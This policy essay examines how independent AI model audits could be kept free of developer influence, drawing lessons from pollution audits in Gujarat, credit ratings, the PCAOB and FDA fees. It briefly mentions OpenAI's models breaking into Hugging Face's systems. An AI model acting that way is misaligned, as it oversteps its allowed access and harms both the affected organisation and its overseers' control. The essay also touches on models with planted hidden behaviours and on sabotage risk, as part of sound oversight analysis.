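The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published how it applies each part:

| Part of AEF-1 | What it requires | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended queries, ideally the model's internals; enough computing power and time to explore | Requests versions without safety training; says publicly if its access was insufficient |
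| Conflicts of interest | No organisational or financial control by the developer; clear disclosure of potential conflicts | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and discloses this; never accepts funding that depends on the results |
| Analytic autonomy | Evaluators control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | Writes its own public report; developers see it first and can point out confidential business information |
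| Transparent methods and results | Enough detail for readers to interpret the results | Lists the tests, tools, settings and model versions, and when it had access |
| Sensitive information | Limited exceptions to transparency | Withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property; developers can't redact bad results; says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the company can't take its findings out of context. A similar rule would have helped HireVue's readers.

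The checklist's section on conflicts of interest has the clearest gaps. Bak-Coleman points out that it has a question about whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman's source for this example is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. A former OpenAI employee also worked on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, and that report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

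AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so, although evaluators must disclose any shares a competitor holds in them. Bak-Coleman adds that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A few more questions, covering the last four years and any job offers, would easily close most of these gaps.

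An auditor's fear of losing future access is harder to fix with a checklist. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing, so it can't help evaluators that developers refuse to let in.

### Who checks the auditors?

Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, and readers mostly have to trust their answers. Other professions use accreditation, in which an outside body checks an auditor's competence and independence before the auditor starts work. Licensing goes further by making this approval a legal condition for doing certain audits. In a quality review, inspectors sample finished audits and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

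Kalkar and colleagues want a body to decide which organisations qualify as independent verification organizations (outside assessors approved by a public authority) and to keep checking that they still do. This body could be part of a regulator or stand alone. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate such organisations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would then depend heavily on the clearinghouse instead of on developers.

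Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board for AI in 2022. US financial auditing already has one, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. A board with similar powers could enforce terms that evaluators now negotiate one company at a time, such as rotation and cooling-off periods. It could also read evidence withheld from the public, such as what Anthropic redacted from METR's study of its research. Its inspectors, sworn to secrecy, could check whether METR's conclusions follow from that evidence and report only whether the work was sound.

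Requiring official approval for auditors may keep out people who would have found a problem. Raji and colleagues describe how the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years, but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, had exposed them. They also criticise laws that give access only to a narrow group, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which favours academic researchers. Any licensing scheme for AI auditors should therefore leave journalists and other uninvited testers free to keep testing.

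It is also unclear what an accreditor should test, because the methods of AI evaluation and the organisations that might set standards for it are still immature. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the question, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An early scheme could approve organisations for their paperwork because there is no agreed way to measure their skill.

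### One small community

Accreditation would do little about social ties between auditors and developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but thinks accountants' independence rules would probably force it to recuse itself. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would usually have a conflict of interest.

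The ties also involve careers and funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces how people move between the Forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run a programme at one of those charities. Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy and Technology among the exceptions.

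People disagree about which way these ties bias the evaluators. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by a critic who shares the community's fear of human extinction, says the community's flagship project ended up helping AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked evaluators for being too close to effective altruism. METR's criticism of Anthropic's public risk report and Apollo's complaint about its access at OpenAI are some evidence that evaluators don't always go easy on developers.

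Shared views may have more influence on which questions evaluators choose. Evaluators who all worry most about losing control of AI can be honest and still pay little attention to discrimination or bad medical advice. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September 2026 that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Kalkar and colleagues similarly object that current plans focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They want lawmakers, not assessors, to decide which risks need independent checks.

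The best argument for allowing auditors with ties to AI companies is that few other people have the skills. People who can find a hidden objective in a model, or judge whether a training run has gone wrong, often learned how at a frontier company or alongside its staff. Excluding everyone with such ties today would leave audits to people a developer could easily mislead.

This is a good reason to use these evaluators now, but it doesn't justify letting them work alone. Close friends and former partners of the staff under review can still recuse themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Developers could also include outsiders such as security specialists, doctors or experienced financial auditors, who may know less about language models but more about how companies hide problems.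 A further compromise, based on the heart associations' voting rule, would be for evaluators with ties to a developer to do the technical work and for people without ties to approve the conclusions.

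## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor with no personal ties to a company can still depend on it for income. In most audits, the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement known as the client-pays model. The best evidence on how this affects auditors comes from outside AI, mainly from an experiment with pollution audits in India and from research on credit ratings.

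### Who pays now

AI companies do most of the testing of frontier models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, covers 75 public system cards (the documents developers publish about their models) and traces every evaluation they cite to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so were external, about two per system card, and the same few outside organisations appear in the system cards of multiple developers. These organisations get their funding from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some company money.

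OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and some decline. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company says that payment never depends on the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluation also cover pay of this kind, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes. An assessor can still hope for another contract, though. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside this policy call the assessor a "supplier", require OpenAI's written approval before publication and make the terms of the agreement confidential. (OpenAI's 2026 agreement with Transluce leaves Transluce editorial control of its report.)

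A developer that pays for a test may also own it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, approached several potential funders for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 held back. OpenAI therefore has most of the answers to a test that people use to compare its models with those of its competitors.

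METR takes no money from AI companies. It lists donors such as the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office. It used to be less strict about gifts from AI companies' employees. In an older appeal for funds, METR was open to such gifts, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

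METR refuses AI companies' money and still has enough funding. It said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR needs a lot of money because it competes with AI companies for the same researchers. Most other evaluators are less well known, so they may find it harder to fund their work with donations alone.

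AVERI, which supplied the questions for the Gemini pilot, has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and the AI Underwriting Company. Unlike METR, it accepts gifts from non-executive employees of frontier companies. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, no donor provides a majority of the money, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. AVERI mostly does research and advocacy. At the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate, the whole $7.5 million would pay for 12 to 25 audits at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level.

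### Dependence without payment

An evaluator who refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's invitation. Kalkar and colleagues point out that frontier companies either invite evaluators or commission and pay them, and control the terms in both cases. They also report that Anthropic partnered with Accenture to create a full evaluation practice, so Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, now has an evaluation business that Anthropic helped start.

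Several companies also let METR use their models for free for general research, even when it is not evaluating anything for them. METR lists this among its conflicting incentives.

Even so, METR has criticised Anthropic in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%. Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR concluded that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim, but agreed with the claim because of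 other evidence, such as METR's own tests. Anthropic let METR publish the review without redactions.

Funding from donors can also cause problems. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, observes that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Coefficient Giving, for instance, supports AVERI, which campaigns for audits, and also gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. This is not improper, but opponents of regulation can say that the donors are lobbying to create work for their own grantees. Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses with no political mission, hired by government institutes and civil society groups. Evaluators would then have paying clients again, but those clients would not be the developers.

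Leicht also questions the assumption that developers always want reassuring results. A finding that a model can scheme or plan cyberattacks also shows that the model is very capable, and a company may be happy to publicise it to impress investors. Developers can influence which findings get attention by deciding which evaluators get access and what goes into a system card. An evaluator who depends on them might therefore exaggerate what a model can do while being too lenient about the company's safeguards.

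### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there that could cause serious pollution have had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sends a report to the state regulator.

The rules for this system already included several of the usual safeguards. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably made up their readings.

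Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, to the new system and left the other 240 on the existing one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
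| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None until a final round for the study | 20% of readings, without notice |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Staff from engineering colleges carried out the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so the researchers could compare the two readings directly.

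The comparison showed widespread false reporting under the usual system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The re-checks put only 19% in that range and found 59% of plants over the limit. Falsely reporting a plant as just under the limit made sense because it was less likely to attract attention than reporting a very clean result.

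Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants that were not their clients, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system. However, auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit for smoke particles.

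About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

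Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes violations. It often threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but it seldom did so for small violations. Honest audits therefore changed what plants did only where punishment was likely.

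### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

The researchers introduced all the changes as a package, except for the accuracy pay, which they added in the second year. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone:

- If a central pool pays but plants still choose, plants can pick the most lenient auditor.
- If someone else chooses the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take the measurements.
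- If the fee goes up without re-checks, the auditor can keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still invent the readings.
- If there are re-checks but plants still choose, a reputation for leniency remains good for business.

When the accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers did not choose at random which auditors would get this pay, so they can't rule out that another change at the same time caused the rise.

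The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors report more honestly when someone else chooses them, pays them and checks their work. It does not show how much a central fund would achieve if companies could still choose their auditors. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

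### Credit ratings and the choice of auditor

Credit-rating agencies, like AI auditors, judge the chance of something that has not happened yet. They estimate for investors how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies and banks that issued the debt usually paid for the rating, and many top-rated securities turned out to be very risky.

Duflo and colleagues cite two non-randomised comparisons that suggest payment influenced the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams within one agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made by pooling debts. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their ratings predicted later downgrades. So at least some people at the agency could have produced better ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings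 of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Any difference in the agencies' methods would not by itself explain this pattern.

An issuer can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for an opinion and using the best one. This distorts the result even if every agency is honest. Suppose that an AI model has a serious fault, and that any honest auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. If someone assigns one auditor, the faulty model passes 30% of the time. If the company can privately try k auditors and publish whichever report it likes, the chance of at least one clean report is

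1 − 0.7ᵏ,

provided that the auditors' mistakes are independent. With three auditors this is about 66%. Real auditors tend to make similar mistakes, which would lower the figure, but the company still gains from having a choice. METR's pilot with four companies had a mild form of this problem, because any of them could have left without the public knowing.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings up front. This made an agency's fee depend less on giving the rating the issuer wanted, but the issuer could still go to another agency next time. An AI developer could switch auditors in the same way. A public record of every audit a company starts, including those it abandons, would make it easier to spot a company shopping for a favorable auditor.

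### The case for letting the client pay

One argument for the client-pays model is that auditors have reputations to protect. A report is useful to a company only if other people believe it, so an auditor known for approving everything should lose clients. In separate research on the Gujarat market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think reputation works better in markets with only a few large auditors. AI has few outside evaluators, and METR's good reputation is probably one reason developers invite it.

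But a reputation for leniency can also attract clients, as the rest of the Gujarat evidence suggests. The effect of reputation depends on whether the people who read the reports can tell good auditors from bad ones and act on the difference. Plants in Gujarat mostly needed a report that satisfied the regulator. Investors had much more reason to care about the accuracy of credit ratings, and a few large agencies dominated that market, yet reputation did not keep the ratings reliable. Readers of an AI audit will usually know even less about the auditor's work than those investors knew about the agencies' work.

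There are also practical arguments for letting the company hire its own auditor. The company has the money, and nobody has to set up a new institution to collect and distribute it. An auditor who works for the same client for years also learns how its systems fit together. Duflo and colleagues accept this last point and suggest that an outside body could assign auditors for more than one year where they need time to learn a client's business. In every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly, so the alternatives have had few real tests. This is a good reason to try them on a small scale first, but a weak argument for keeping the usual system.

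### What carries over to AI

The new system in Gujarat relied on cheap rechecks. A second person could go to the same pipe ten days later and check whether the auditor's reading was roughly right. Some AI audits could be rechecked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a hiring tool passes women at 90% of the rate for men, another auditor can submit the same applications again. A second team could also rerun a capability test on a saved copy of a model or reread a sample of transcripts, much as METR's reviewers rechecked GPT-5.4's successes. An outside body could recheck a random fifth of such work and pay auditors according to how closely their results matched the rechecks, if developers kept the audited version of the model and gave the second team access to it.

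Much of AI safety has no such reading to compare. Nobody can go back and measure whether a model would sabotage its developer if it had a real chance, or whether managers would cancel a profitable release over a safety concern. A second auditor could review the first one's reasoning, but would only be giving another opinion. Paying auditors more when their opinions agreed would give them a reason to say whatever they expected most other auditors to say. Waiting doesn't help much either, because a rare disaster may not happen for years even if the auditor underestimated the risk.

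Testing auditors with planted faults might fill part of this gap. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. AI researchers already test auditing tools in a similar way, on models with hidden behaviours. An oversight body could give auditors a mix of models with and without planted faults and publish how often each auditor was right. This would measure an auditor's skill at finding planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. It would measure the auditor's honesty only if the auditor couldn't tell the test from a real audit, which would be hard to arrange inside a company.

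Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could do much the same work, but Brundage and colleagues count only a few specialised private evaluators for frontier AI, often focused on particular risks. Choosing at random between a biosecurity group and a group that studies deception would make little sense. For now, an outside body would probably have to match auditors to audits by expertise, and would need its own protection against pressure from developers.

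A similar reform in AI could also bring smaller benefits, because many auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented their readings, and there is no sign that leading AI evaluators do this. A developer is more likely to influence an audit through its choice of evaluator, the scope it agrees to and the time it allows. If evaluators were simply paid from another source, such as a pooled fund, the developer would still control all three. Whoever takes over the payments should therefore also choose the auditor and set the scope, especially for judgments that nobody can check by repeating a measurement.

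## How can audits be paid for without each company hiring its own auditor?

Money for AI audits could come from taxpayers, a charge on developers, an industry fund or insurers. A regulator could also order a particular company to pay for a review. Brundage and colleagues discuss several of these options but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table compares these funding options by who pays, who sets the amount, who picks the auditor and what happens if a company stops paying. The last question matters because a company has the most reason to stop paying when it expects a bad report.

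| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who picks the auditor | If a company stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The public | The legislature | A government institute, which may do the work itself | Nothing changes, but the legislature can cut the budget |
| Compulsory levy | Every company the law covers | A public body, by rule | Whoever the law names | Legal action |
| User fee | The company that wants a review | The law, often after talks with industry | The regulator, which uses its own staff | No review, so no approval |
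| Voluntary industry fund | Its members | The members, by agreement | The fund | The fund shrinks or the others pay more |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The company under review | The reviewer's price for the scope the regulator sets | The regulator, or the company with its approval | The regulator can penalise it |
| Insurance | The company, through its premiums | The insurer | The insurer, or the company from an approved list | It loses its cover |

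Every company that a rule covers pays a levy, while a user fee pays for a particular service, such as the review of one product.

### Taxes

A government institute that tests models itself does not rely on developers for business, so they could not punish it by switching to another auditor. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models, an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release.

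Politicians could still cut a government audit agency's budget or pressure its staff. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. It proposes that a federal clearinghouse oversee private auditors instead.

Funding audits through taxes also makes the public pay for checks on products that companies profit from. Kalkar and colleagues think developers should pay, because they create the risks and know the most about them but may spend too little on reducing them. Developers would probably recover some of the cost from their customers anyway.

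### The levy behind US accounting oversight

The closest precedent for a levy is the accounting support fee, which funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This board registers and inspects the firms that audit US listed companies, sets standards for them and disciplines them. The fee funds only the PCAOB, and listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

Each year the PCAOB submits a budget to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for approval. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the total fee can't exceed the expenses that the law allows the PCAOB to recover. The PCAOB then divides the fee among companies. For 2026, listed companies owe $280.3 million, and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million, according to Ho's *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts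 to Spending* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues note that a company that fails to pay faces legal action.

This levy is a good model for collecting money, because a public budget determines the amount and no company can refuse to pay. But it provides little evidence that levies make auditors more honest, since it leaves the auditor's relationship with the client unchanged.

Compulsory fees don't remove political pressure either. The total fee for 2026 was 18.4% lower than the year before. The SEC cut the pay of the PCAOB's chair by 52% and that of its other board members by 42%, according to CFO Dive. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the PCAOB expected to end the year with 817 staff, 47 fewer than a year earlier. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione, the SEC's chairman defended control of the budget as a check on the board's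 considerable power and said that the fee "functions as a tax". The cuts may be sensible, but whoever approves an overseer's budget can use it to weaken the overseer.

### What drug-review fees changed

Until 1992, taxpayers alone paid for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let the agency charge drug companies. The fee for one application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. The company pays, but the FDA does the review, so the company can't choose a lenient reviewer.

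The fees were meant to speed up reviews, and the FDA agreed to deadlines in return for the money. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 fee law to 9.9 months after another law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Congress also made it easier for drugs to qualify for faster review during those years, so the fees probably don't explain the whole change. They are easier to connect to an earlier drop, from a median of 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the fee law, according to the review for emergency physicians.

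Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings. In a 2008 version of the research, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline had such problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings, but a revised analysis still found the link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the 2012 study also contained clear data errors and left out other obvious factors that could explain the result.

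Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (again including Nardinelli), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they later needed a black box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carpenter and colleagues, because the overall rate of warnings might barely change if the deadlines led to worse decisions only for drugs approved just before a deadline.

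Faster reviews also helped patients who needed the new drugs. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs that later left the market took at most about 56,000. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The estimates of harm depend on the quality of the data on how many people each drug injured, and a single widely used drug, such as the painkiller Vioxx, could change them considerably.

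A bigger worry for AI is that the FDA now depends on money from the companies it regulates. Fees made up over 70% of its budget for human drugs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. Every five years the agency and the industry negotiate behind closed doors over how to use the money, while patients and consumer groups get separate meetings. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research suggesting that these negotiations have increased the industry's influence and lowered scientific standards. The UK's medicines regulator depends on industry even more. About three decades after the UK introduced fees, they covered 86% of the cost of regulating medicines, according to *The Political Sociology of NICE*.

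Companies can also influence a regulator in other ways. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how FDA officials seemingly worked with Biogen on a plan to approve its drug aducanumab, and how staff move between the agency and the industry. But an AI levy could at least avoid the FDA's bargain if the legislature set the amount in public and attached no promises about speed.

### Reviews that a regulator orders

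The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order an outside expert, known as a skilled person, to review a financial firm. The FCA always sets the scope and the firm pays, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The FCA used this power 31 times that year. It appointed the expert in 5 cases, and the firm did so in the other 26. When the firm appoints the expert, it nominates someone and signs the contract if the FCA approves, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*. The firm appointed the expert in all eight reviews that began between April and June 2026.

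In practice, most firms still choose and pay their own reviewer. But they can't narrow the questions, and a reviewer who is too lenient with one firm risks losing the FCA's approval for the next job.

The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost an average of £2.5 million. Nazir reports in *Advice firms turn to early intervention* that more firms now fix problems early or accept voluntary restrictions to avoid a review. The threat of a review can therefore improve firms' behaviour at little public cost, though outsiders may learn less about what went wrong if no review takes place.

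For AI, a regulator's power to order a review would be most useful after an incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, a regulator could have ordered a review with the model access and infrastructure data that METR and Redwood Research lacked. Kalkar and colleagues point out that someone would first have to define what triggers such a review.

### Funds that companies join by choice

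The International Accord is an agreement to make garment factories safer, funded by the brands that buy from them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the brands that sign it pay sliding-scale fees that also depend on how many brands have signed. The money supports a central secretariat and programmes in each country. A similar fund for AI could collect money from the banks, hospitals and employers that buy AI systems, and Brundage and colleagues also mention payments from such buyers. The Accord's main weakness is that joining is voluntary.

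In a July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary AI Assessment Fund for frontier companies. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the initial money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million.

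That should be enough money, because even the smallest of these contributions would probably cover a year of auditing at AAL-3, the second-highest assurance level. But the fund could not make a company pay, so a company could leave after an unwelcome report or threaten to leave before one. Companies would also have a large say in the fund's first rules if their own industry body set it up. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would be a public body that assigns auditors, but it too would rely on an opt-in fee.

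The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a US nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, limits its dependence on industry by also taking public money. It typically gets balanced funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry, according to *HEI Sponsors*. According to HEI, the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on its board, which then appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors or the EPA. One committee chooses and oversees the studies. The other reviews the finished work, and HEI publishes all results, according to *HEI's Research and Review Processes*.

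One of its projects was much like an audit. The Harvard Six Cities Study had linked air pollution to early deaths and played a large part in setting US limits on fine particles, so both the industry and the EPA wanted an independent check. In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues compared a sample of the data with the original records, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods. They found few errors in the data and reproduced the original results. An institute that takes carmakers' money therefore published findings that supported stricter limits on pollution. This is only one case, but it suggests that industry money need not decide the result if the sponsors don't choose who does the work.

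Joint funding can become unbalanced, though. EPA grants for the Health Effects Institute's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while other industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, according to the *HEI Annual Report 2025*. EPA contracts for separate energy research more than doubled. In September 2025 the EPA awarded the institute another $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov. That averages $3 million a year, less than the earlier $4.3 million.

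### Insurers

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie recount that it became the first of the TÜVs, the German inspection bodies that now test products from cars to medical devices. Insurers have good reason to want accurate inspections because they pay for accidents.

An AI insurer could offer lower premiums to companies that pass a credible audit, or refuse to cover companies without one. Koivula and Tlaie expect AI to be harder to insure than cars, because a failure in a widely used model could cause losses around the world at once. They also want clear liability laws, since a company that never has to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy insurance. Even with such laws, an insurer has no financial interest in losses beyond the most it might have to pay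 out, so it would have little reason to pay for an audit of risks so large that they would bankrupt it too.

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They want a law that makes companies pay an evaluation fee in advance into a single fund. Frontier developers would pay first, and businesses that use AI would join them later. The fee would depend on how much evaluation a company's systems are likely to need, with a sliding scale like the Accord's. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

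A separate fund administrator would collect the money, assign the auditors and pay them. It would sit inside the body that decides which auditors qualify, but with its own governance, and neither companies nor auditors would help to govern it. The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the audits themselves.
- **A protected reserve** pays for repeat tests and for investigations after incidents. Neither the companies nor the original auditors could veto this work.
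- **Shared methods and new entrants** covers grants for training, new testing methods and tests of auditors' skill.
- **Public reporting** pays for publishing combined findings from many audits.
- **Administration and oversight** covers security, appeals, financial audits and other running costs.

To choose an auditor, the administrator would ask qualified organisations to submit evaluation plans. A committee with fixed-term members would oversee the choice. The administrator would first check each bidder's expertise, security and staffing, and compare prices only among those that met the requirements. If several did, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The company could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

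The administrator would pay auditors in stages, for example after they collect the data, deliver the evidence and submit the final assessment. Before paying, it would confirm that certified people had done the work and followed the agreed plan. It would not need to see the findings, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that seeing them could threaten its impartiality. Auditors would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

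These rules remove the incentive to please the company, but unlike the Gujarat experiment in its second year, they don't reward auditors for being right. Kalkar and colleagues rely on quality reviews for that. Reviewers would examine a mix of randomly selected audits, high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and the review results would affect who got the next assignment.

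Under both this plan and the AI Assessment Fund, the fund would choose the auditor. A company could leave the voluntary fund, while the compulsory one could take the company to court. But the voluntary fund could start as soon as a few companies agreed, whereas the compulsory one needs a new law and several institutions that don't exist yet.

### Small companies, delays and capture

A review can be expensive for a small company. One review of an insurance intermediary cost £257,940, according to a freedom of information reply from the FCA (2026). A levy based on spending would be easier on small developers, but it would not cover the cost of auditing them. At a rate of 0.05%, a company would need $600 million of capital spending for its levy to cover the cheapest audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level. Larger developers would have to subsidise the rest. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce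 the number of audits by requiring them for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but not for low-risk ones, such as drafting emails.

Assigning auditors centrally could also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite a gap of about two months between model releases at leading labs. If the administrator had to invite bids, compare plans and settle objections for every release, the model might be out of date before the auditor started. Nobody has tried this for frontier AI, so the length of the delay is unknown. The administrator could avoid much of the delay by assigning an auditor to a developer for a year or two and holding the competition before the term begins.

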